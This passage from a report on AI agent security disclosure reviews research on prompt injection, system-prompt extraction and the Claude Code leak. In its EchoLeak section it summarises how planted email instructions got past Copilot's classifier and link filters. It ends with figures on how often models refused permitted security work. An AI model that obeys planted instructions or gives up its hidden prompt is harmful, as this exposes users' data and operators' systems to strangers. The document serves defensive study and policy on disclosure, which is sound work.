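| Windsurf | 0% | 43% | 35% |
| Average | 20% | 70% | 71% |

The exact prompt added 50 points on average, but the gain ranged from 10 on Cline to 87 on Cursor. An attacker without the prompt already beat Cline most of the time and never beat Windsurf. The smaller differences may be due to chance. On Copilot, for example, the related prompt scored 15 points higher than the exact one, and there is no obvious reason why worse information should help.

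The last column matters most when deciding whether to publish. When an older version of an agent's prompt was already public, publishing the current one added nothing to this attack on average. So an operator who rewords a leaked prompt probably gets little protection from doing so, and a vendor that releases only an older prompt gives away almost as much as one that releases the current text.

The 20% average may understate what an attacker could do without the prompt. Xie and colleagues also tried a handwritten attack, which succeeded 50% of the time on the same simulated agents. A skilled person without the prompt might therefore have succeeded more than 20% of the time, which would mean the prompt adds less than 50 points to the success rate. But the comparison is imperfect because the handwritten attack came from earlier work that had also extracted the agents' prompts.

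Xie and colleagues then tested their strongest attack texts, tuned on eight sample requests instead of two, on the real products. The average success rate was 50%, down from 87% on the copies. It was 72% on Trae, 63% on Cursor and 41% on Copilot, while the handwritten attack averaged 2%. These results don't show how much the prompt contributed, because Xie and colleagues never tried the automated attack on a real product without the prompt.

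An attacker who knew the prompt but had prepared for the wrong model did much worse. When Xie and colleagues switched the copies to GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and reused the same attack texts, the average success rate fell from 87% to 26%, and the rate on Copilot fell from 85% to almost zero. So knowing which model is used can also help an attacker, at least when the attack is finely tuned.

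The study has other limits. Xie and colleagues judged only the agent's first response in the simulations, so they may have counted commands that a later confirmation step would have stopped. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. The attack also starts only after the malicious tool has reached the agent, and a real attacker would have to get it there.

Some details help an attacker much less than a prompt does. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested in June 2025 how much knowing whom to address helps an attacker. They planted text meant to make a simulated banking agent running on GPT-4o email the user's personal data to a stranger.

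| What the planted text named | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither the user nor the model | 12.69% |
| The wrong user | 11.1% |
| The wrong model | 11.1% |
| The right user | 15.8% |
| The right model | 14.25% |
| The right user and the right model | 16.79% |

Knowing both names added about 4 points, and a wrong guess subtracted about 1.6. These differences are very small. If Alizadeh and colleagues used the same 64 combinations of task and attack as in their main test, 1.6 points is one case and the 4-point gain is two or three. An evaluation report also doesn't need to name a user, so it would reveal only the model's name, which added less than 2 points.

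Nasr and colleagues' test of the MELON defence falls between these results, since full knowledge of the defence raised the attacker's success rate by 19 percentage points. It could have added at most 24, because the attacker already succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge. Knowing any configuration can add at most 1 − s₀, where s₀ is the success rate without it, so its value shrinks as attackers get better at working without it.

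### Attackers who need the configuration less

Some attacks work without being tailored to one configuration. CAISI's attacks, for example, also worked in three environments they weren't designed for. However, these environments belong to the same test as the original one and are probably more like it than real products would be.

Secrecy is also likely to protect less because attackers are becoming more capable. In a November 2026 study, Kurakin and colleagues had four Gemini models of increasing general ability attack the same targets. The table shows the share of scenarios each attacker broke within 150 attempts.

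| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Average of all seven targets | 58% | 58% | 61% | 77% |

Most of the improvement came with the strongest attacker. The three Flash models performed about equally, but Gemini 4 Argon more than doubled the success rate against two of the targets. Kurakin and colleagues also compared five attacking models with their scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models with higher scores were mostly better at prompt injection too, which suggests that attacks on agents will improve as models get better at hacking in general.

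These attackers had some inside information. After each attempt they received feedback and a numerical score. The score gave partial credit for getting the agent to choose the right tool, and more for each correct input, so an attacker could tell when it was getting close. A real attacker who plants text in a stranger's inbox usually learns much less. An attack also counted as a success only if the agent called one particular tool with almost exactly the right inputs, so the attackers probably knew that tool's definition. They could not see the target's reasoning in these runs. Kurakin and colleagues do not state whether the attackers could read a system prompt.

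We therefore can't tell from the study how much a system prompt helps an attacker, but it does show that the attacker's ability can matter more than some kinds of information. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, letting the weaker attacker read the target's reasoning raised success by 12 points, while replacing that attacker with Gemini 4 Argon raised it by 39. The targets that anyone can download, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, lost more than 90% of scenarios even to the weakest attacker, so extra information could have added less than 10 points.

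A stronger model could instead gain more from seeing a configuration, since it may spot weaknesses that a weaker one would miss. An experiment like QueryIPI with attackers of different strengths, each with and without the prompt, would settle this. In the closest experiment so far, by Kurakin and colleagues, a store of old attacks helped the weaker attacker a great deal and the stronger one hardly at all. That pattern might not carry over to configurations, because an attacker has to interpret them, while old attacks are ready to use.

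### Recovering a hidden prompt

The second factor depends on whether attackers can get the configuration themselves. Most of the research concerns the system prompt, which a model may reveal if asked in the right way. In January 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (*Just Ask*, 2026) had an AI coding agent try to get 41 commercial models to reveal their system prompts. Twelve were closed models available only through a provider. The agent had up to 20 attempts per model and learned as it went which approaches worked. By the researchers' measure, it succeeded with all 41, and 33 needed only one request.

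That measure is agreement between answers. Zheng and colleagues had no original to compare with for most of the models, so they checked whether a model described its instructions in the same way each time. Software turned each answer into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. For two answers with lists a and b, the similarity is

(a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. The consistency score averages two such comparisons, one between answers to the same approach and one between answers to different approaches. A score of 0.7 or more counted as a successful recovery.

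The 100% success rate depends heavily on that threshold. Of the 41 models, 37 would count at a threshold of 0.75, 30 at 0.80, and 19 at 0.85.

More fundamentally, a model's answers can be consistent and still be wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer at least once, and six of those never named the right one. Two answers can also agree because both are generic. In an example Zheng and colleagues use to explain their method, the answers score 0.891, but both mostly describe a helpful, honest assistant that declines harmful requests. Nearly any commercial model could give that description from its training alone. A model accessed directly through a provider may not even have a long hidden prompt to reveal.

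Zheng and colleagues' grading of the results is more modest than the headline. They classed only 2% of the recovered prompts (one model, Grok) as word for word. Another 29% contained detailed rules and priorities, and 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and general principles.

A known original is much better evidence, because it lets researchers measure whether the answer is true. Zheng and colleagues had originals for several products:

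| Product | Where the original came from | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| A subagent of Claude Code | Outsiders unpacked it from the software | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI published it | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI | Open-source code | 0.87 |
| Codex CLI | Open-source code | 0.67 |

These figures show that the method can recover the meaning of a real prompt, although a similarity of 0.87 does not mean that it recovered 87% of the text. In tests with known prompts, Zheng and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.94 between the consistency score and the true similarity. This is a fair reason to take the score seriously, but the models whose original prompts nobody could check may still have given answers that were consistent yet generic.

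An attacker needs little skill to extract a model's system prompt. On Claude Sonnet 4, a plain request reached a similarity of 0.80, and the full method reached 0.89 after ten attempts. Telling a model to keep its prompt private had little effect. In a test on four leading models of the time, a one-sentence instruction lowered the average similarity from 0.72 to 0.68, and a long warning that listed the known methods lowered it to 0.59.

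Zheng and colleagues concluded that prompt secrecy "is not achievable with current technology". A larger study from November 2026 suggests that some models can now keep their prompts secret.

Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, avoided the verification problem by writing the prompt themselves. Their project, Nevan, gave each model a system prompt that contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered part of the time by a human researcher, then tried to get the code. It succeeded only if the exact code appeared in a reply. Each character could be any of 62 letters and digits, which makes about 5 × 10^28 possible codes, so a model could not have produced the right one by guessing or from its training.

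Of 363 models, 296 (82%) revealed the code, 50 did not, and 17 turned out to be unusable for the test. The attacking agent ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model that also revealed the code. It extracted the code from 59 of the 296 models in five and a half hours without supervision.

The 50 models that did not reveal the code include most of the newest ones from the leading American developers, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and every GPT-6 model in the test. Slightly older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5 revealed it, as did Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which Zheng and colleagues had questioned in January, also revealed it. The results of the two studies therefore agree where they overlap, and the best models seem to have improved since January.

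A failed attack is weaker evidence about a model's security than a successful one. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues ran roughly 2,700 conversations with the hardest models and got only one more capture, but someone else might find a method that works. They also point out that models may protect a random code with no stated purpose less than something they recognise as a password or a medical record.

The more important limit for publication is that an exact code is not much like a configuration. A model can protect a 16-character code while freely describing its tools and rules, and Nevan would count that as a success for the defender. Nevan therefore probably understates how much of a prompt's meaning leaks, while the consistency score in *Just Ask* probably overstates it. Xie and colleagues found that a related prompt worked as well as the exact one, so attackers using their approach need only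 the meaning.

### Who would have had it anyway

Attackers don't always have to extract a prompt themselves. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point to public GitHub collections with the system prompts of Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products. These collections have over 137,000 stars (user bookmarks). For an agent in them, q is close to 1, and publishing its current prompt probably adds very little.

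An agent that works inside one company is different, because outsiders usually can't question it and probably nobody has posted its prompt. If QueryIPI's averages applied to such an agent, publication could add most of the 50 points. A public product that runs on one of the newest models may fall in between. Its prompt may be hard to extract, but attackers can still infer a good deal from how it behaves.

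Extraction also recovers only what is in the model's input. That includes the system prompt and tool definitions, but usually not the threshold of a classifier that screens the model's output or the criteria a silent monitor uses to flag an account. Neither *Just Ask* nor Nevan gives any reason to think that attackers already have those details. The high recovery rates are therefore an argument for publishing prompts and tool definitions, but not the rest of the configuration.

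### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the readable source code of Claude Code. Because Anthropic did not choose to publish it, the leak is a better natural experiment than the voluntary releases, but it is one case with no comparison group.

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public software registry. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that links compressed code to the original source. VentureBeat reported that the file exposed 512,000 lines of code in 1,906 files and that Anthropic blamed a packaging error. Fortune (2026) reported that the leak exposed the harness but not the model. Readers could see the whole permission system, the checks Claude Code runs on each command, the definitions of more than 40 tools, and switches for 44 unreleased features.

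Anyone who had installed the product already had much of this. VentureBeat notes that earlier releases contained the same program in compressed form, with all its text extractable, so the readable version mainly saved research time. The system prompts were part of that text. Zheng and colleagues checked the Claude Code subagent against an original that came from people who had unpacked the npm package. In the formula, q was close to 1 for the prompts. For the permission code, it was probably high among experts with time to spare and low among everyone else.

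Within days, Adversa AI, which sells security testing for AI, reported a flaw in Claude Code's permission system (*Critical Claude Code vulnerability*). Users can set deny rules that forbid the agent to run particular commands, but in some circumstances Claude Code skipped those rules and showed a general request for approval instead. A forbidden command would then run if the user approved it, or if the agent was working unattended in a setup that approved such requests automatically.

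The flaw was in the product before the leak, and someone could have found it by experiment. The readable source made it far easier to find, because it showed where the shortcut was and why Anthropic's engineers had taken it. A comment recorded their assumption, which held for commands people type but not for commands an AI model writes. Compression normally strips out comments, so an attacker with the old compressed release would have had the faulty code without the comment that explained what was wrong with it.

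The source also contained a safer version of the same check, which Anthropic had written but not yet included in its public releases. On 4 April, four days after the leak, Adversa AI added a note that Anthropic had apparently fixed the flaw in version 2.1.90. Publicity may have sped up the fix's release, as supporters of full disclosure would predict, but Anthropic might have been about to release it anyway. A flaw with no ready-made fix would have taken longer to patch.

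SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) quotes Adversa as finding that the model itself refused some of the plainly malicious commands in its tests, so the deny rules were not the only protection. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SecurityWeek that the leaked code was "not a foolproof roadmap to exploitation" but gave real insight into how Claude Code enforces permissions and resists abuse.

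Attackers had the same code as Adversa and at least as much reason to read it. VentureBeat describes an analysis by Jun Zhou of Straiker, another AI security company, which identified three possible attacks on Claude Code that the readable source made easier. VentureBeat gives no example of anyone using them.

The attacks that followed exploited news of the leak. Trend Micro found that within 24 hours criminals had set up fake "leaked Claude Code" pages on GitHub that installed data-stealing programs. The same operation had been running since February under the names of more than 25 other software brands, so the leak only gave it new bait. Trend Micro still expected longer-term risks from the code itself, including the discovery of more flaws.

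None of these accounts reports an attack that used the leaked code to break into a user's computer. SOCRadar's *Claude Code Leak* (2026), last updated on 1 April, also found no public evidence of stolen user data or of a break-in at Anthropic linked to the leak. That is mildly reassuring, but one day is far too short to draw a conclusion, and Adversa says that Claude Code gave no warning and kept no record when it skipped a deny rule, so a victim might never have known. Investigators would also have had trouble telling whether the leak had caused a break-in, because malicious versions of axios, an unrelated and widely used package, appeared on npm only hours before the leak.

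The leak offers better evidence about defenders than about attackers. Outsiders found a serious flaw that Anthropic had left in its public releases, and users had an apparent fix within four days. Nobody knows how many attackers found the same flaw, or others that haven't been reported. If the leak mainly saved research time, it did so for both sides, but only defenders had a reason to announce what they found.

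Anthropic could not take the code back. Its takedown request briefly removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations from GitHub, including many it had not meant to target, and it then withdrew the request for all but one repository. By then, programmers had used AI tools to rewrite Claude Code in other programming languages. A company can publish a withheld configuration later, but if it publishes too much, it can only change the product. Deliberate publication would reduce the risk from fake downloads, since curious developers would have an official copy to read.

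## Whether a delay gives time for a fix

Anthropic apparently fixed the Claude Code flaw within days of the leak, helped by a safer version of the code its engineers had already written. A disclosure deadline is based on the assumption that most flaws can be repaired within weeks or months. Whether this is true for an AI agent depends on which part of the system has to change.

### Who can repair each layer

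The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Layer | Who can fix it | How long it may take | Whether users must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness code | The vendor | Days to months | Only if they run their own copy |
| Permissions | The operator or user | Minutes, once they know of the problem | Often, and they may lose a feature |
| System prompt | The operator | Minutes to rewrite, longer to test | No |
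| Outside safeguards | Whoever runs the classifier or filter | Days to weeks | Rarely |
| Model training | The model's developer | Weeks to months | Operators may have to switch models |
| Mixing of instructions with data | Nobody yet, for agents that do every kind of task | Unknown | They might have to accept a more limited agent |

Harness code is ordinary software. If the vendor runs the agent on its own servers, one change protects every customer. If the agent runs on users' computers, users have to install the update, and organisations are getting slower at installing updates. Tenable (2026), summarising Verizon's annual report on data breaches, says the median time to patch grew by 11 days in a year.

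Permissions are the quickest layer to change because an operator can turn off a tool without waiting for the vendor. But operators need to know about the problem first, so a long private delay can leave them exposed when they could have protected themselves on the first day. An operator can also rewrite a system prompt in minutes, although Litvak's results suggest that operators should test the new wording before relying on it.

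Retraining the model is much less certain to work. Piao and colleagues question how a data scientist could "patch" an AI vulnerability this way, and expect defenders to buy add-on filters instead. A vendor can update a filter quickly, but the new version may stop only the reported attack and similar ones. Three versions of Claude Fable were released in five months, so a new model can arrive within a 90-day deadline, but the developer can't promise in advance that it will resist a particular attack.

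The last layer is the reason prompt injection exists. Adir Gruss, chief technology officer of Aim Security, calls it a basic design flaw that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), he says the remedy is either ad hoc controls or a new design that separates the two more clearly. Plan-then-execute agents are one such design, but they suit only some tasks.

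Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent can be vulnerable because of how its components interact, even when each one works as expected. This makes blame harder to assign, but it can make repair easier, because a successful attack often needs several steps and the vendor can block whichever step it can fix fastest.

### EchoLeak, from report to publication

Gruss was speaking about EchoLeak, a flaw his company had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's Office applications. An outsider could hide instructions in an email to an employee. When the employee later used Copilot, it could follow those instructions and send confidential data to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

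Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025, after about three months of studying Copilot, and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, then found further security problems around the flaw in May. It finished the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft said no customer had been affected.

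Gruss considered five months very long for a flaw like this. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since Microsoft had to involve the right teams and explain the problem to them. A 90-day deadline would have expired by 1 May, and CERT/CC's usual 45 days by mid-March. If Aim had published on either date, attackers could have read about the flaw before Microsoft finished fixing it.

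*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past a classifier that looked for planted instructions, a filter that removed links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule that limited outside content. The changes it reports include stripping some links and images from incoming material and, reportedly, an option to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. These changes to the harness and permissions closed this route for stealing data, but they didn't train the model to distinguish a stranger's instructions from its user's.

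Microsoft had already closed a similar route in July 2024. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher found that February that a phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and put sensitive data into a link. That attack required the user to click, but EchoLeak, which Aim found six months after the fix, did not. Amazon dealt with a data leak in its assistant, Amazon Q for Business, by no longer displaying links. This probably closes more routes than a filter does, but users lose a convenient feature.

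Reddy and Gujral conclude that coordinated disclosure prevented harm. That is plausible, but nobody knows whether an attacker would have found EchoLeak in those five months. Customers may also struggle to notice such attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a comparable flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers and might never have appeared in the customer's own security logs. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, well within 90 days.

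### When no single vendor can close the weakness

Microsoft could fix Copilot, but it could not fix other developers' agents. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on the day of publication that EchoLeak was an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products (*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, 2025). The risk arises whenever an agent can read private data, receives text from strangers and can send data out, and many useful agents do all three.

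Aim waited for Microsoft's complete fix before publishing, which it hoped would make other vendors "wake up". The delay protected Microsoft's customers but not other vendors' customers. Those vendors could not look for the same problem until June, when attackers could start looking too. Aim did offer interim protections to its own clients who used other agents.

Telling every vendor in January would also have had problems. Within 90 days, vendors fix about 85% of the flaws that Project Zero reports to them. If 20 vendors shared a weakness, and each independently had an 85% chance of fixing it in that time, the chance that all 20 would fix it in time is 0.85^20, or about 4%. When the weakness is in the models themselves, and the same attack text works on several of them, even the fastest vendor may have no complete fix.

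In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) take problems like these as evidence that established vulnerability disclosure practices are increasingly unsuited to AI security. They argue that existing reporting methods are "doomed to fail" if applied to AI unchanged. Most software flaws are well-defined mistakes in a program, which the vendor can correct. AI weaknesses usually affect many kinds of model, attackers can exploit each one with an enormous number of different inputs, and defences are immature. Outsiders also find reports harder to verify because developers keep their models and data confidential. Bieringer and colleagues expect existing methods to suit agents even less, since agents have more complex inputs and outputs and may contain several models.

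They conclude that it remains an open question how to disclose responsibly when a fix may not exist. They propose that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches called "disclosure datasets". Developers would then share the cost of preparing material for the next round of improvements, and the interval between batches would give providers time to limit access or add conventional protections. They also want an independent body to receive reports, check claims and control who sees sensitive details.

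Batches of attacks suit model training because a developer would rather train on thousands at once than one at a time. But a model that resists last quarter's batch may still fail against an adaptive attack, so publishing the batch afterwards isn't necessarily safe.

EchoLeak went through the ordinary process of private report, repair and public advisory, which mostly worked, though slowly. The process was faster for ShadowLeak. Bieringer and colleagues' phrase "doomed to fail" is therefore too strong for agents as a whole, but their argument is much more convincing when the only repair is to the model.

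### What a vulnerability record can describe

The same division appears in how people record flaws. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public list that gives each disclosed software flaw an identifier. A typical record might list a flaw as affecting versions of a program before 3.2. Anyone running version 3.1 then knows they have the flaw and that updating will remove it.

EchoLeak has an identifier, CVE-2025-32711, but its record is less informative. In the copy kept by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, the version field contains only a dash, and a tag marks the product as an "exclusively hosted service". Customers can't look up which version they were using, though they also have nothing to update. The severity is also uncertain, since Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Microsoft assumed that the damage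 could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data, and the database's score includes neither assumption.

A model's tendency to follow planted instructions fits the format even less well. If one version follows them in 9% of attempts and the next in 1%, the second is safer but not fixed. Both rates may change with the system prompt and tools. A single identifier for the tendency would cover nearly every model and might never be closed. Giving each successful attack text its own identifier would have produced 8,648 records from the Gray Swan competition alone. Bieringer and colleagues would instead record which known weaknesses attackers are exploiting, and in what systems.

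Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, propose a separate database for AI vulnerabilities, with 15 fields in each record:

- **Identification:** an identifier, the vendor, the details of the model, and the affected products
- **The flaw:** the type of weakness, its root cause, a description, its impact, a severity score, and how an attacker could exploit it
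- **The response:** the mitigation and the current status
- **The source:** references, the date of the report, and who made it

They also suggest reassessing severity as a system's behaviour changes, which would help with models that developers keep updating. Several of these fields would improve on EchoLeak's record. But for an agent, the list lacks an attack success rate and the number of attempts behind it. A status such as "patched" or "unresolved" also doesn't describe a weakness that attackers can still exploit, but less often. The exploitability field covers the specific steps an attacker must take, so whoever publishes a record would still have to decide whether to withhold part of it.

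### How AI has changed the timing

AI models now find large numbers of ordinary software flaws, which affects how fast vendors disclose them and attackers exploit them. The evidence is mostly about conventional code, so it applies better to an agent's harness than to its model.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave large US organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws. The programme began in April 2026 with 12 partners, including Anthropic, and IBM joined in May. Mosk compared these 13 with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Access more than doubled the number of flaws the Glasswing firms disclosed, adding about 36 per firm each month.

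The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22 for these firms. A vendor usually reserves an identifier when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw, so a short gap suggests that the firms were disclosing new discoveries and not clearing a backlog. It doesn't prove that they were fixing flaws faster. As Mosk notes, a vendor that finds a flaw itself may reserve the identifier only once the fix is ready, and the number of flaws that firms said they had found themselves rose from about 4 to 32 a month. The gap can also be much shorter than the time a vendor has known about a flaw. EchoLeak's identifier was reserved 63 days before publication, but Microsoft had known about the flaw for about five months.

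Better evidence on repairs comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to vendors and records when they fix them. Glasswing firms fixed these flaws no more slowly after gaining access, although they were handling many more. Before that, they fixed only 28% within 90 days. This figure covers only flaws that the vendor eventually fixed and the programme published.

These measures may also miss a large backlog. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, whereas Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck counted 1,611 AI-discovered flaws with a 90-day disclosure deadline. Vendors had released only 27 patches for these flaws by 21 July.

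Data on attackers are more mixed. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. This median covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, though *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reported it as half of all flaws being exploited within 80 days. Known exploited flaws were a small minority, with VulnCheck adding one to its list for roughly every 70 flaws that vendors and others published.

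In the same data, however, the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, and the number exploited within 31 days stayed at about 200. Mosk likewise detected no change in how many of the Glasswing firms' flaws attackers exploited, though his estimates rule out only a doubling, not a smaller increase.

Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found a much shorter median time of 5 days, down from 8.5, between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA's list is smaller than VulnCheck's and concentrates on threats to US government networks, so the two medians describe different sets of flaws. Both suggest that attackers have become faster at exploiting the flaws they choose.

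Official guidance already calls for faster patching. A 2026 CISA directive, BOD 26-04, recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. Publication deadlines, by contrast, are under pressure to lengthen. According to Garrity, more than 150 of Anthropic's findings were still unpublished after the deadline in its own disclosure policy.

### Shorter or longer delays

Faster attackers can be a reason to shorten a deadline, because they may find the flaw while it is still secret. Suppose attackers have a 0.1% chance each day of finding it on their own. Their chance of finding it within 90 days is 1 − 0.999^90, or about 9%. If AI raises the daily chance to 0.5%, the 90-day chance rises to 36%, and halving the deadline to 45 days lowers it to 20%. People who favour shorter delays can add that vendors have AI too, and that the Glasswing firms handled twice as many disclosures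 without slowing down.

But the deadline lowers this risk only if it makes the vendor fix the flaw sooner. If there is still no fix after 45 days, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker who hasn't found it, and attackers now need less time to use it. This is the reason for longer delays, and it is stronger when vendors have more reports than they can handle or users are slow to install updates. China's rules go furthest in this direction. Since September 2021, they have forbidden researchers to publish details before a fix is available and required vendors to tell a government ministry about a flaw within two days. A rule like this could prevent anyone from ever publishing a weakness in a model.

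The case for shorter deadlines is stronger for flaws in a hosted agent's harness, since the vendor can protect everyone with one change and has little reason to take five months once its staff know how to handle such reports. When users install the agent themselves, they need some extra time after the fix to update it. For a weakness that only a better model can reduce, changing 90 days to 45 or 180 makes little difference, because no repair is expected by any of those dates. An early notice like Project Zero's would help operators more, especially if it named the risky combination of permissions. Such a notice in January 2025 could have prompted other vendors to examine their own agents five months before they read about EchoLeak.

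## What developers and evaluators disclose today

Operators learn about an agent's security mostly from its developer's system card, which usually comes out with the model. Developers have no common standard for measuring prompt injection, so each has chosen its own test and way of reporting the result. Anyone comparing two agents first has to work out whether the published figures measure the same thing.

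### Four developers, four kinds of report

The table summarises VentureBeat's comparison of what four developers had published about prompt injection by the end of May 2026. Connectors are links between a model and outside services, such as email.

| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google, Gemini 3 | Meta, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 244-page system card | System card | Model card and a separate safety framework report | Documentation for its safeguards |
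| What the agent did | Tool use, coding, computer use and browsing | Used connectors | No injection test published | 97 tasks from AgentDojo |
| Attacks | Adaptive | Already known | None published | From a public benchmark |
| Effect of repeated attempts | Shown on three of the four kinds of task | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Safeguards | Off and on | One score only | None tested | Off and on |
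| Outside attackers | One-week bounty | No bounty for injection | None found | None found |
| Example of a result | 31.5% of browser attempts succeeded with safeguards off, 0.5% with them on | Robustness score of 0.963 | No figure | 17.6% success with safeguards off, 1.75% with them on |

Unlike with an attack success rate, a higher score is better on OpenAI's measure. The previous model, GPT-5.4-thinking, scored 0.998. If the scores are the share of attacks that each model resisted, the share that succeeded rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%, even though the two scores are close.

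Meta's figures are for LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards that anyone can add to a model. It combines a classifier that looks for planted instructions with a second check on what the agent is doing. Operators who run a Llama model without LlamaFirewall don't get the lower rate. Operators who use it may not get that rate either, because the test used a public benchmark, and CAISI found that new attacks succeeded far more often on that benchmark than known ones.

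Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to prompt injection but gave no number. Developers can also publish results outside their model cards. In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues reported attack rates for Gemini 4 Argon in a research paper, which a buyer who reads only model cards could easily miss.

Anthropic published the highest figures of the four developers, mainly because it ran harder tests and included results from tests without safeguards. A developer can avoid an embarrassing headline by testing only against old attacks or by publishing nothing.

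In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI made the broader claim that the model is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. But jailbreaks come from the user, and a model can get better at refusing harmful users without getting better at ignoring instructions in a stranger's email. Buyers of an agent therefore need a separate figure for prompt injection.

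### What the safeguard condition adds

Anthropic's browser result for Opus 4.8 shows why a report has to state whether safeguards were on. Professional attackers made ten attempts to hijack the model in each of 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of its training. With thinking mode on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. With thinking mode off and safeguards on, no attempts succeeded.

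These are shares of attempts. Of the 1,290 attempts in each condition, about 406 worked without safeguards and six or seven worked with them. Anthropic also counts the environments in which at least one attempt worked. Given only the attempt rates, the share of such environments could be anywhere from 32% to 100% without safeguards, and from about 1% to 5% with them.

The two rates apply to different customers. Anthropic's products Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork come with the full set of safeguards, but companies that build on Opus 4.8 through its API (the interface that lets other software call a model) get the model without them. If one of those companies built a browser agent and quoted the 0.5% rate, the figure would reflect safeguards its customers don't have.

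In the coding tests, 7.03% of single attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 2.09% with them. Coding was safer than browsing without safeguards but riskier with them, because the safeguards cut the success rate by a factor of about 60 in browsing and about three in coding. An operator can't assume that a safeguard that works well on one task will work as well on another.

Safeguards may help less against a persistent attacker. VentureBeat reports that in the computer-use tests of Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

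Attackers can learn from the two published rates that agents built on the bare model are easier targets, but they could probably have guessed this. The information is more useful to the operators of those agents.

In July 2026 The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent had succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. Attacks on Opus 4.8 had already failed in all 129 environments with safeguards on and thinking off. Readers can't tell how much has changed unless they compare results under the same conditions.

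They also need to check that the test hasn't changed. The 2.64% browser rate for Fable 5.1 without safeguards is about a twelfth of Opus 4.8's, but Anthropic used fewer environments and reused attacks from its work on an older model. Some of the improvement could come from the easier attacks.

### How much of the configuration Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states the configuration separately for different tests. The prompt injection tests used the final snapshot, the version of the model at the end of training, with the usual fallback to Opus 4.8.

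Other tests in the same card used different configurations. To test whether the model would help a malicious user, Anthropic gave it Claude Code's standard tools and system prompt but turned off the product's additional safeguards. Some tests on its chat site, claude.ai, used a "near-final" version of the system prompt, so customers may have received slightly different wording at launch. The difference probably doesn't matter, but Litvak's experiments are a reason to disclose it.

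In the Claude Code test, Anthropic also measured how often its models refused legitimate work. It ran 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted security requests ten times each. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and completed 98.4% of the permitted ones. Claude Opus 5 refused fewer malicious requests (83.6%) and completed more of the permitted ones (99.7%).

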